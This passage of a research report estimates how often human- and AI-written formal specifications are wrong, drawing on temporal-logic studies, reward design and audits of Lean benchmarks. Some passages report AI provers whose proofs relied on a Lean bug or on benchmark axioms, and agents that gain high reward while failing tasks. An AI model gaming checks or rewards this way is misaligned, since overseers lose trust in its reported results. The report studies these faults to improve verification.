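Low dependence amounts to assuming that the checker automatically repeats the original failure one time in 20 and otherwise works independently. For moderate dependence it is one time in seven, and for high dependence one time in two. However good the checker is, the chance of missing an error can't fall below 5, 14 or 50 percent respectively. Herberger and Boring criticise THERP for inconsistently covering the range between zero and complete dependence, and the gap between 14 and 50 percent is indeed wide.

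In the SPAR-H worksheets, the level depends on whether the same people do both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and in the same location, and whether anything new prompts the second attempt. The next table applies these rules to a clause with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. It assumes that an independent checker misses 40 percent of errors, the average for one person reading a spreadsheet.

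| Who checks the clause | Dependence | Chance that it is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The author, immediately, at the same desk | Complete | 2.0% |
| The author, the next day, at the same desk | High | 1.4% |
| The author, the next day, with a new prompt such as an example run | Moderate | 1.0% |
| A colleague, immediately | Moderate | 1.0% |
| A colleague, the next day | Low | 0.9% |

By these rules, an author who rereads a clause immediately removes none of the errors, and one who rereads it a day later removes only 30 percent. A colleague who reads it the next day removes 57 percent. An author who returns to the clause with an example run removes as many errors as a colleague who reads it immediately, so a new source of information can partly make up for the lack of a second reader.

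The assumption about immediate rereading is somewhat too harsh, since a few students in Panko's first wall experiment fixed their spreadsheets when they checked them. In another experiment, 70 people rechecked their own spreadsheets and missed 70 percent of their logic and omission errors, the same as the table's figure for high dependence.

The worksheets may be too optimistic about readers who work separately. They assign moderate dependence to different people working in the same place at about the same time. If the second and third readers in Panko's inspection experiment each had that level of dependence, a group of three should find 92 percent of the errors, given the individual detection rate of 63 percent. High dependence would give 83 percent, which matches the actual result. For the teams that inspected program code, moderate dependence predicts 50 percent and high dependence predicts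 40 percent, while the actual rate was 44 percent.

The worksheets probably underestimate dependence here because they cover only the circumstances of the check, not how hard the error is to see. Even a second reader who has never met the author is less likely to catch a common mistake, such as a misreading of "if", than the worksheets imply.

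## How often do people misstate a single rule or reward?

The two human reliability methods gave error probabilities of 1.1 and 16 percent for one short clause. In studies where people translated single sentences into temporal logic, the error rates have mostly been higher than both estimates.

### Translating English into temporal logic

Greenman and colleagues ran their LTL study in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another, and software selected which to show next, partly by favoring questions that produced disagreement. Greenman and colleagues then made a test from the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions. They gave it to 57 students in the same course a year later, then to 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students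 explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

In the test's three tasks, people wrote a formula for an English sentence, explained a formula in English, or judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The questions were about a panel with three coloured lights or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The table gives the share of wrong answers. Its bottom row includes only errors that the researchers classified, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

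| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judge a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |

People made about twice as many errors in writing formulas as in explaining them. This may be partly because people can explain a formula correctly without understanding it. For example, someone who translates `Red until Green` as "Red is on until Green is on" is right, but doesn't necessarily know what "until" means in LTL.

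The researchers' 28 percent comes from only 58 formulas, two per person, so the true rate for such a group could easily be anywhere from 18 to 40 percent. The students' 47 percent counts as errors 18 formulas that fit a reasonable but unintended reading of the question. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must be off first. Accepting all 18 would lower their error rate to about 41 percent. On the other hand, some people wrote correct formulas despite a misunderstanding. Someone who writes `(Red until Blue) and eventually Blue` probably doesn't know that "until" already requires Blue to come on, which makes the second half redundant.

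### The commonest mistakes

Mistakes with "always", usually leaving it out, affected between 12 and 18 percent of the formulas in each round. The word can go missing from the middle of a formula as well as from the front. One question asked for a formula stating that the red light is on for zero or more states, then turns off and remains off. A correct answer is:

`Red until (always (not Red))`

Without "always", it becomes:

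`Red until (not Red)`

The shorter formula requires only that the light be off at some point. A light that comes back on exposes the difference:

| Red light, state by state | Meets the requirement? | With "always" | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, on, then off forever | Yes | true | true |
| On, off, on, then off forever | No | false | true |
| On forever | No | false | false |

Another mistake caught specialists as well as students. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first, 15 students and two formal-methods researchers made the error in this formula:

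`eventually (Red and next (always (not Red)))`

It looks right if "eventually" means "the first time that Red comes on". But in LTL any state will do, so a light that flashes five times satisfies the formula on its last flash. The correct version rules out earlier flashes:

`(not Red) until (Red and next (always (not Red)))`

Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption about "eventually" in a published robotics paper.

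When judging traces, people most often misread "until". In 40 answers, they thought `Red until Blue` could be true even if Blue never came on. The word often allows this in English, where someone told to "stay here until I call" may never get a call.

A language's designers can make some of these mistakes easier to catch. The students who used "after" to join two clauses got no error message. Their language, Electrum, treated a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted their formulas but gave them a meaning the students didn't intend. After hearing about this, the board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed to allow the unwritten "and" only at line breaks. With that change, a syntax checker rejects the formula.

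### Do the error rates hold up elsewhere?

An error rate of 28 or 47 percent is about ten times what one would expect from spreadsheets and code, but the test was not a fair sample of specification work. The researchers had selected questions because people got them wrong. They asked participants to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an engineer could also use a tool to test their meaning. Students got full credit for any honest attempt. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than many in real specifications.

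The error rate also depends on which questions are asked. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reused three of the five writing questions and reported that the original participants had answered them correctly 43 percent of the time. If both papers marked the answers in the same way, the original participants got those three questions wrong 57 percent of the time, but the other two only about a quarter of the time.

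Teaching and selection seem to matter just as much. In the closest thing to a replication, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave the original test to students at a UK university who had chosen a specialised course on self-programming agents. One class got 92 percent of all the answers right, compared with about 76 percent for the 57 US students. Even if all the UK students' mistakes were in written formulas, they would have got only about 30 percent of formulas wrong.

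The UK students then took a new test on a version of LTL for runs that end, where a formula such as `next Red` is false in the last state because there is no next state. People at a research symposium on this logic answered some of the same questions. Students on a US embedded-systems course took two tests on ordinary LTL, one before any lecture on it and a harder one afterwards.

| Group | People | Wrong formulas written | Wrong explanations |
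|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium researchers | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| US students, before a lecture | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| US students, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the groups closely because they did not all answer the same questions. The symposium researchers did worse than the UK students, probably because they had no lesson on the rules for finite runs and were asked to finish in 15 minutes at a conference. Fewer than half of them claimed to know this version of the logic. But in every group, writing was harder than explaining, as in the earlier study.

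*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern of mistakes from an online tutor. About 254 people answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent wrong, and mistakes with "always" were again the most common. The 23 percent can't be used as a base rate for writing formulas, because the questions were multiple choice, which made them easier, and the tutor was designed to return to each learner's weak points, so the questions were also harder than a random selection.

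These studies come from overlapping teams, so their results still lack independent confirmation. Together, they suggest that people with some training get roughly 20 to 50 percent of short but tricky formulas wrong when they write them without a tool. The rate should be lower for routine formulas, perhaps much lower.

### Choosing a rule by example

Prasad, Austen and colleagues reused the three questions in an experiment on a different way to arrive at a formula. They recruited 50 people online who could program but were not assumed to know LTL. Each participant read an English sentence and decided which of a series of example traces fitted it. Software then eliminated formulas inconsistent with those decisions. The novices ended up with the correct formula 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 percent for the trained people who had written formulas in the two earlier studies.

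The comparison favours the novices, because the software's list always included a correct formula. Their lead also came from one question, about a light that is on exactly once, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other two. Even so, people who couldn't read the notation did at least as well overall as people who could.

The same experiment covered access-control policies, which state who may do what, such as which staff may grade an assignment. People who chose from four formal policies without judging examples picked the right one 40 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the problem. Those who judged examples were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, although the improvement was statistically significant on only two of the three problems. People familiar with a notation also made mistakes. In another task, 13 people who regularly worked with text-matching patterns chose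 from a list without examples, and none of them got both of the hardest problems right.

### Vacuous passes in hardware

Hardware engineers have used temporal logic on commercial designs for decades. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously, meaning for the wrong reason, in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design.

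In this work, a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For example, if a design never issues a request, `always (request → eventually grant)` passes even if the engineer replaces "eventually grant" with something impossible. A vacuity checker makes such replacements automatically. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the general idea as searching for properties that one could strengthen without making them fail.

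The 20 percent covers three kinds of fault, although people often take it as a measure of bad specifications alone. If the request formula passes vacuously, the design may have a bug that blocks all requests, the engineer's model of the surrounding equipment may never send one, or the formula may name the wrong signal. Only the last is a misformalization. Beer and colleagues said that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in one of these places, while Purandare and Somenzi say that it often does.

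The share of properties that are vacuous because the engineer misstated them is therefore probably well below 20 percent. But not every wrong formula is vacuous. If a design issues a request in its first state and grants it, the formula without "always" passes non-vacuously, and a vacuity checker won't flag it. The total share of wrong properties could be above or below 20 percent.

The word "typically" also suggests a rule of thumb from one company's experience rather than a careful count. Still, the figure has advantages over the classroom studies because it comes from professionals working on real designs, and because nobody chose the properties for their difficulty. It describes the first run, so the fair comparison is with code that has just compiled, not with released software.

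### Reward functions

The reward function that trains a reinforcement-learning agent is also a kind of specification, but most designers do not derive it from a written requirement. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues reviewed ten papers on self-driving cars and asked the researchers behind them how they designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process wrote a weighted sum of things they cared about, then adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

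Only one of the ten papers fully described the learning problem, including how long a time step lasts, what ends a run, and the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with such gaps also have more faults in their rewards, but did not test this.

A small example shows why the missing details matter. Suppose a delivery robot at a customer's door earns 1 point for each second it stays there with the parcel and 15 points for handing the parcel over, which ends the run. Each score looks sensible on its own.

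| Conditions | Hand over at once | Keep waiting | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, 60-second limit | 15 points | 60 points | Wait until the last moment, then hand over |
| Points lose 10% of their value per second, no time limit | 15 points | At most 10 points | Hand over at once |

The same reward function is wrong under the first set of conditions and right under the second. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether the designer made an error, and the designer can later introduce one by changing only the discount factor.

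Booth, Knox and colleagues followed the review with a 2023 study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, which identified two ways the practice goes wrong. One is overfitting, where a designer tunes the reward to suit one learning algorithm and it then works badly with another. The other is an invalid task specification, where the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what the designer wants, as with the robot that waits at the door. Trial and error can hide both problems, because the designer stops adjusting once one agent behaves well.

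Not every faulty reward does harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes tests of nine deliberately faulty rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a goal by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time, or measured it over too small an area. In a traffic simulation, too small a penalty for acceleration did not lower performance on the true goal, but too small a penalty for changing lanes did, and performance fell abruptly as the agents became more capable. A designer who tested the second reward only on a weak agent could have thought it harmless. Because the researchers chose the faults, these tests show what reward errors can do but not how often designers make them.

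*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that designers can use to check a reward function before relying on it. The measure shows how well the function's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's ranking. This resembles the use of example traces for LTL, since people judge behaviour instead of reading a formula. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants, a weakness it shares with example traces.

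Counts of faulty rewards are easier to find when AI models wrote the rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests Eureka and URDP, two systems that use language models to write reward functions, on 20 tasks in which a robot manipulates objects.

| Fault | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| No useful learning signal | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| High reward while failing the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

No reward can have both faults, so about 32 percent of Eureka's rewards and 17 percent of URDP's had one or the other. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and difficult tasks may have raised the rates, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how often human designers would make these errors. The split between the faults is more informative. A designer quickly notices a reward with no learning signal, because both the score and the success rate stay near zero. A high reward for a failed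 task is as easy to miss as a formula that is too loose, unless the designer watches what the agent does.

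## How often are reviewed collections of formal statements wrong?

The people in the temporal-logic studies worked alone and could check the syntax of their formulas but not the meaning. People who publish collections of formal statements have more time, often have colleagues who review the work, and know that others will rely on it. Most of the recent evidence on their accuracy comes from Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements, programs and proofs that a computer can check. Researchers gather Lean statements into benchmarks that test how well AI systems prove theorems or write correct programs, and several groups have audited these benchmarks since 2025.

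### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes a formal statement and then a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this guarantee covers only the formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether the statement matches the English sentence it translates, or whether the English sentence was right.

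Suppose an engineer using Lean wants to prove that two counters in a program are always equal, and writes this as `x - y = 0`. If x and y are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 100 is 0 and the formula is true whenever x is no larger than y. The engineer could prove it for a program whose counters read 2 and 100, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof.

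Benchmark statements have even less protection, because most come without a proof. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for the proof, and Lean checks only the syntax and types. The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one Lean command report success without a kernel-checked proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to an AI system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, relied on the bug.

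### Program specifications in CLEVER

*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, adapted from a well-known set of 164 Python exercises. Each problem has an English description of what the program must do and a formal specification written by a person. An AI system must write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the human one. Then it must write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification.

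*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark using AI systems built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When a system could not prove its own specification equivalent to the human-written one, it had to say whether one of them contradicted the description or the test cases, or whether both were defensible readings of the English. By this standard, 80 of the 161 human-written specifications (50 percent) were wrong. Another 13 were defensible but never matched an AI system's reading, and the audit did not count them as errors.

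CLEVER's own team reviewed the errors from Claude's runs one by one and accepted all of them, so the list is unlikely to contain many false alarms. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 between them also faulted 77 of the 81 entries on the list (80 with faulty specifications and one with a faulty supporting definition). They faulted eight of the other 80 entries too, mostly where Claude had seen two defensible readings, so a stricter judge might put the error rate slightly above 50 percent.

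Checks that took less effort had found far fewer faults. According to Sosso and colleagues, an earlier group that tested the specifications automatically on generated inputs flagged 18 of them. When Claude tried to write programs and prove them correct, it noticed a fault in 44 of the 81 faulty entries, but for 34 others it proved that its program met the faulty specification. These proofs were more common when the fault was of a type that weakens a specification, occurring in 13 of those 17 entries compared with 21 of the other 64.

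### AI-written specifications for the same problems

As part of the audit, AI systems also wrote specifications for all 161 problems. The table gives the share that counted as valid, meaning that the system later compared its own specification with the human version and rated its own an acceptable reading of the English. The guided prompt also included examples, test cases and advice on writing specifications.

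| AI system | Simple prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 76% |

The rest include cases where the systems ran out of time or failed to finish the comparison, so not all of them were wrong. With the simple prompt, Claude found a fault in ten of its own specifications and timed out on four. With the guided prompt, it found faults in two, or about 1 percent. Sosso and colleagues also report a 98.8 percent success rate for Claude, which counts a problem as a success if any of three runs produced a valid specification.

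These results are less certain than the 50 percent for the human specifications. Each system judged its own work, and CLEVER confirmed the verdicts on its own specifications but not on the AI-written ones. Sosso and colleagues did inspect Claude's output. When Claude went on to prove programs correct against its own specifications, it sometimes found faults the comparison had missed. The advice in the guided prompt also came from Claude's analysis of its first attempt at the same problems, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. But even if Claude had overlooked several faults for each one it reported, its error rate would be well below 50 percent.

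### Competition problems in miniF2F

The miniF2F benchmark, first released in 2021, has 488 problems from textbooks and mathematical competitions, each written in both English and formal notation. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions by hand and found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements. The three groups into which they sorted the faulty statements add up to 38 percent of the benchmark.

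| Group | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 16 | A problem about cube roots uses a Lean function that gives unexpected values for negative numbers |
| Simplified | 88 | An equation comes with three extra assumptions that its denominators are not zero |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | A problem about two points where a line meets a curve gives their coordinates as four numbers that satisfy the equations |

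The cube-root problem shows how easily a mathematically competent author can go wrong. It asks for a proof that if the cube root of *r* plus its reciprocal is 3, then *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5,778. This is true for cube roots as taught in school. But Lean's power function, which has to work for every exponent, gives a positive result when a negative number is raised to the power 1/3. Some negative values of *r* therefore satisfy the condition, and for those *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative, not 5,778.

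Many of the simplifications are not errors in the usual sense. The problem in the last row asks for the distance between the two points, and the original formal version gives the right condition and the right answer but leaves the prover less geometry to do. Ospanov and colleagues count it because a contestant would get no credit for solving an easier problem. Goedel-V2, an AI prover from 2025, proved 73 of the 81 excessively simplified statements but only 55 of their restored versions. For a safety specification, however, an equivalent statement that is easier to prove would be an advantage.

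Other simplifications lost content. One Olympiad problem asks the solver to prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal, but its formal version included only the inequality. The share of miniF2F statements with an error that would matter in a specification is therefore between 3 percent, which counts only the unprovable statements, and 40 percent.

### AnnalsChallenge, after expert review

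The most careful authors in these audits were Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), a team of mathematicians mostly at Imperial College London. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, they wrote Lean statements by hand over ten months for the main results of 50 papers in the Annals, a leading pure mathematics journal. Team members with Lean experience then reviewed each statement for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and departures from the original paper.

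After that review, the team ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the findings themselves. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, or 22 percent. With only 50 statements, the long-run rate for such a team could be from about 13 to 35 percent. The sample also included mostly results that were easy to state. The team rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems were to formalise, and 36 of the 50 statements came from the easiest of five levels.

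For seven more papers, the audits found that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One bound, for example, included the logarithm of a quantity that had to be at least 2, because at 1 the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. Specialists would supply the assumption without thinking, but a formal statement has to include it. In all, 18 of the 50 statements needed some correction after the experts had finished with them.

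The team fixed all the known errors before releasing the collection in August 2026, and had heard of no others when it wrote the paper. By 2 October, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. Those 40 cannot be false, but some could still be weaker than the published theorems.

### Two counts for Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems in Lean, which Google DeepMind started and volunteers help to maintain. People wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics have to approve every contribution. Browning and colleagues mention the same collection, with very different figures:

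| Source | Corrections | Statements | Corrections per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | 291 | 7,559 | 3.8 |
| Browning and colleagues | 511 | 3,604 | 14.2 |

Much of the difference in the number of statements comes from what each source includes. The 7,559 include 2,144 tests and 608 basic facts about definitions, which the project's website hides by default. Without these, 4,807 remain. The collection was growing, and the other paper's count is probably a few weeks later than Browning and colleagues' count of 2 October 2026, which could account for part of the remaining gap. Browning and colleagues may also have counted some variants of the same problem together.

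The later paper probably has fewer corrections because the two papers count different things, though neither gives a reason. Growth can't explain the difference. Browning and colleagues counted corrections the project had merged, and one statement can need several. For example, *Formal Conjectures* lists four separate changes that corrected a single problem about graphs. The maintainers sorted the 291 misformalizations by type, so they may have treated repeated corrections as one case. Alternatively, 291 may be an older figure that stayed in the paper through a revision.

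Both ratios leave out undiscovered errors, so neither is an error rate. A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements that the maintainers had frozen so that AI systems could be tested on the same set. At least 14 did not faithfully state the intended claim. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. Because 43 of the 100 were tests and basic facts, the rate for research problems may well be higher.

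### Faults that software can prove

Reading statements one at a time is slow, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for faults in five benchmarks. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the programs also produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as numbers that make a supposed theorem false.

Some of the 398 faults are the same mistake counted more than once, because the researchers searched 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F. Taking one version of each benchmark (for miniF2F, the one with the most faults) leaves 368 faults in 6,844 problems. Of these faults, 199 are axioms in the ProverBench benchmark. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI system could cite it instead of proving the theorem. That spoils the test but does not mean the theorem is misstated. The remaining 169 faults come to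 about 2.5 per 100 problems.

This rate is a minimum, and probably far below the true one. No version of miniF2F had more than 13 certified faults, but Ospanov and colleagues found 185 faulty statements by hand. A program can prove that a theorem is false or that its conditions contradict each other, but not that the author left out part of the question.

The programs also certified eight faults, including three counterexamples, in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F. Ospanov and colleagues say they have a formal proof of every corrected statement. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two groups used different releases or one of them is mistaken.

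AI models can look for mismatches in meaning that such programs miss, but the models in this study raised many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, while only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. People still had to sort through the warnings, and people also make mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three statements that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

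### Error rates side by side

The table lists the audits. ProofNet, in the last row, is a set of 371 undergraduate problems, and its figures include only certified faults.

| Collection | Who wrote the statements | Who found the errors | Share wrong before the audit | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Benchmark authors | AI systems, confirmed by the benchmark authors | 50% | Repairs in progress |
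| miniF2F, any mismatch | Researchers | Lean experts | About 40% | 1.6 certified faults per 100 statements |
| miniF2F, unprovable only | Researchers | Lean experts | 3% | As above |
| AnnalsChallenge | Mathematicians, with expert review | AI systems, confirmed by the mathematicians | 22% | None found so far |
| Formal Conjectures, 100 frozen statements | Google DeepMind staff and volunteers, with expert review | Maintainers, with AI help | At least 14% | Corrections go into later versions |
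| ProofNet, certified faults only | Researchers | Checking programs | 1.3 per 100 statements | 0.3 per 100 statements |

The two collections with the best-documented expert review have lower error rates than CLEVER and than miniF2F by its strictest count. But the collections differ in difficulty, and each audit defined errors differently, so we can't tell from the table how much the review helped. Browning and colleagues don't report how many mistakes their reviewers fixed before the AI audits. The error rate in their first drafts must have been at least 22 percent and was probably higher.

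Not every collection is this bad. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had AI provers work through parts of CLEVER and a similar benchmark, VERINA. The provers found 17 faulty entries out of 49 in CLEVER but only six out of 189 in VERINA, counting faulty programs as well as faulty specifications. They did not have the English descriptions at first, so they could easily have missed specifications that were consistent but wrong. Even so, using the same method on both benchmarks, they found faulty entries about eleven times as often in CLEVER as in VERINA. Error rates therefore seem to vary as widely among people who write formal specifications as among people who write spreadsheets.

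All these rates are for whole statements, so they are not comparable with error rates per spreadsheet cell.

### Which mistakes people make in Lean

Sosso and colleagues had Claude classify the faults in CLEVER's specifications. The table gives the most common or instructive types. Five of the 80 specifications had faults of two types.

| Mistake | Specifications | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
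| Wrong reading of the description | 21 | The specification describes a different task, for instance with the midpoint of the range in place of the median |
| "And" where the author meant "implies" | 15 | A condition on the input becomes a requirement |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Lean groups the parts of the formula differently from the author |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Wrong outputs satisfy the specification |
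| A rule that covers invalid inputs | 7 | No program can comply, for instance because a list would need a negative length |
| Missing edge case | 4 | The specification overlooks a case such as an empty list |
| Subtraction or division that loses information | 4 | 2 − 3 becomes 0 |

For a program that must return the square root of any non-negative number, a sensible specification is "for every *x*, if *x* ≥ 0 then the output is right". Replacing "if ... then" with "and" gives "for every *x*, *x* ≥ 0 and the output is right", which is false for *x* = −1 whatever the program does. The same mistake is possible in temporal logic, where `always (request and eventually grant)` requires a request at every moment.

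Missing brackets can have the opposite effect. Suppose a function must return a list of the right length, and each entry must be correct if its position is valid. The intended formula is `length_ok ∧ (valid → correct)`, where `∧` means "and". Without the brackets, Lean parses it as `(length_ok ∧ valid) → correct`. A function that returns a list of the wrong length then satisfies the specification, because `length_ok ∧ valid` is false.

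Sosso and colleagues attribute 48 of CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications, or 60 percent, to pitfalls of writing in Lean. In *Formal Conjectures*, 112 of the 291 misformalizations, or 38 percent, come from misunderstanding Lean's syntax or the way it represents numbers and other objects. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups classify errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures put a wrong logical connective under "misrepresentation", their largest category at 48 percent, while Sosso and colleagues count writing "and" for "implies" as a Lean pitfall. Counting that mistake as misrepresentation would leave 34 of CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications, or about 42 percent, with a Lean pitfall.

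Some of the Lean-specific errors are hard to see even for a reader who knows the mathematics. One definition in Formal Conjectures required all the coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition until someone limited the requirement to the powers that occur in the polynomial.

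A program specification that lacks a constraint on the output is too loose, because more programs satisfy it, while a theorem that lacks an assumption covers more cases and may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe omissions as making a statement weaker, which is right for a missing part of the conclusion but not for a missing assumption. In their main example, a ProofNet problem leaves out the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. They say the theorem needs this assumption, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include. The formal version is more general than the textbook's, and whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose of the collection.

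Some of the errors in Formal Conjectures came from the sources. In 23 cases the source relied on an unstated convention, in 15 the literature contained a miscopied version of the problem, and in one the original mathematics was wrong.

Only two of the faults in Claude's specifications for CLEVER came from Lean's notation. Most of the others were missing constraints or misreadings of the task. Software that looks for risky notation would therefore have caught few of Claude's errors, though it would have caught many of the human ones.

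### Specifications of verified programs

Programmers who prove their code correct against a specification get more feedback than most benchmark writers, because a failed proof often exposes a mistake. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code meets a formal specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, citing the project's 2009 paper, write that the developers had to revise their specifications extensively to match the behaviour they intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that specification defects make up a substantial share of the problems that proof attempts expose in industrial projects. They give no counts, so their remarks support the view that specifications are seldom right at first but don't provide an error rate.

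A specification can still contain faults after a proof is finished. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three of the most advanced distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate by sending messages. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

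José Miguel Faria (2017) quoted the paper's main qualification on a mailing list about system safety. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. The bugs they did find were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the unverified code that connects each system to its surroundings, all of which the proofs assumed to be correct.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. One of its examples is whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer asks a bank's server to add $50 to an account, gets no reply, and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't forbid the server to act on both requests, a server that adds $100 satisfies it, and a correct proof can show that it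 does.

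## How often are specifications written by AI models wrong?

When an AI model drafts a specification, a person usually still has to explain what the system should do and decide whether to accept the draft. The person can make mistakes in both steps, however good the model is, and the model adds errors of its own. Published estimates of how often models' drafts are wrong range from about 1 percent to more than 95 percent, largely because researchers define a wrong draft differently.

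### Three tests of a draft

A draft parses if the tool accepts its syntax and types. It passes a check if it gives the right answers on examples, or if a model checker or prover reaches the expected result. It is faithful if it matches what the person meant.

A specification can pass some of these tests and fail others. Without its "always", the request formula becomes `request → eventually grant`, which parses and gives the right verdict on every example whose only request comes at the start. It isn't faithful, though, because it doesn't cover later requests. A faithful draft can also fail a check, for instance if it uses the signal name `req` when the checker requires `request`.

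Several studies from 2026 applied one or more of these tests. In *TLA+-Bench*, by Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, models wrote specifications in TLA+, a language for concurrent and distributed systems. Two studies used C programs and verifiers, which are tools that try to prove programs correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, used Frama-C, and *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, by Fan, Tran and colleagues, used VeriFast. In *CodeSpecBench*, by Chen, Dai and colleagues, models wrote Python code that checks a function's inputs and results. *Beyond Compilation* covers 227 textbook theorems in Lean. The table gives shares of all drafts, and a dash means the study has no comparable figure.

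| Task | Model | Parses | Passes a check | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ (July) | GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | – |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | – |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | – |
| Frama-C, faulty programs (October) | GPT-5.5 | 81% | – | 26% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | – | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 57% | – | 24% |
| VeriFast, from English (June) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o together | – | 25% | 71–83% |
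| Python, single functions (April) | GPT-5-mini, the best of 15 | – | 47% | – |
| Python, real projects (April) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 15 | – | 20% | – |
| Textbook theorems in Lean | GPT-5.2 with tools | 87% | – | About 60% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 94% | – | Up to 94% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | – | Up to 95% |

### Why good drafts fail checks

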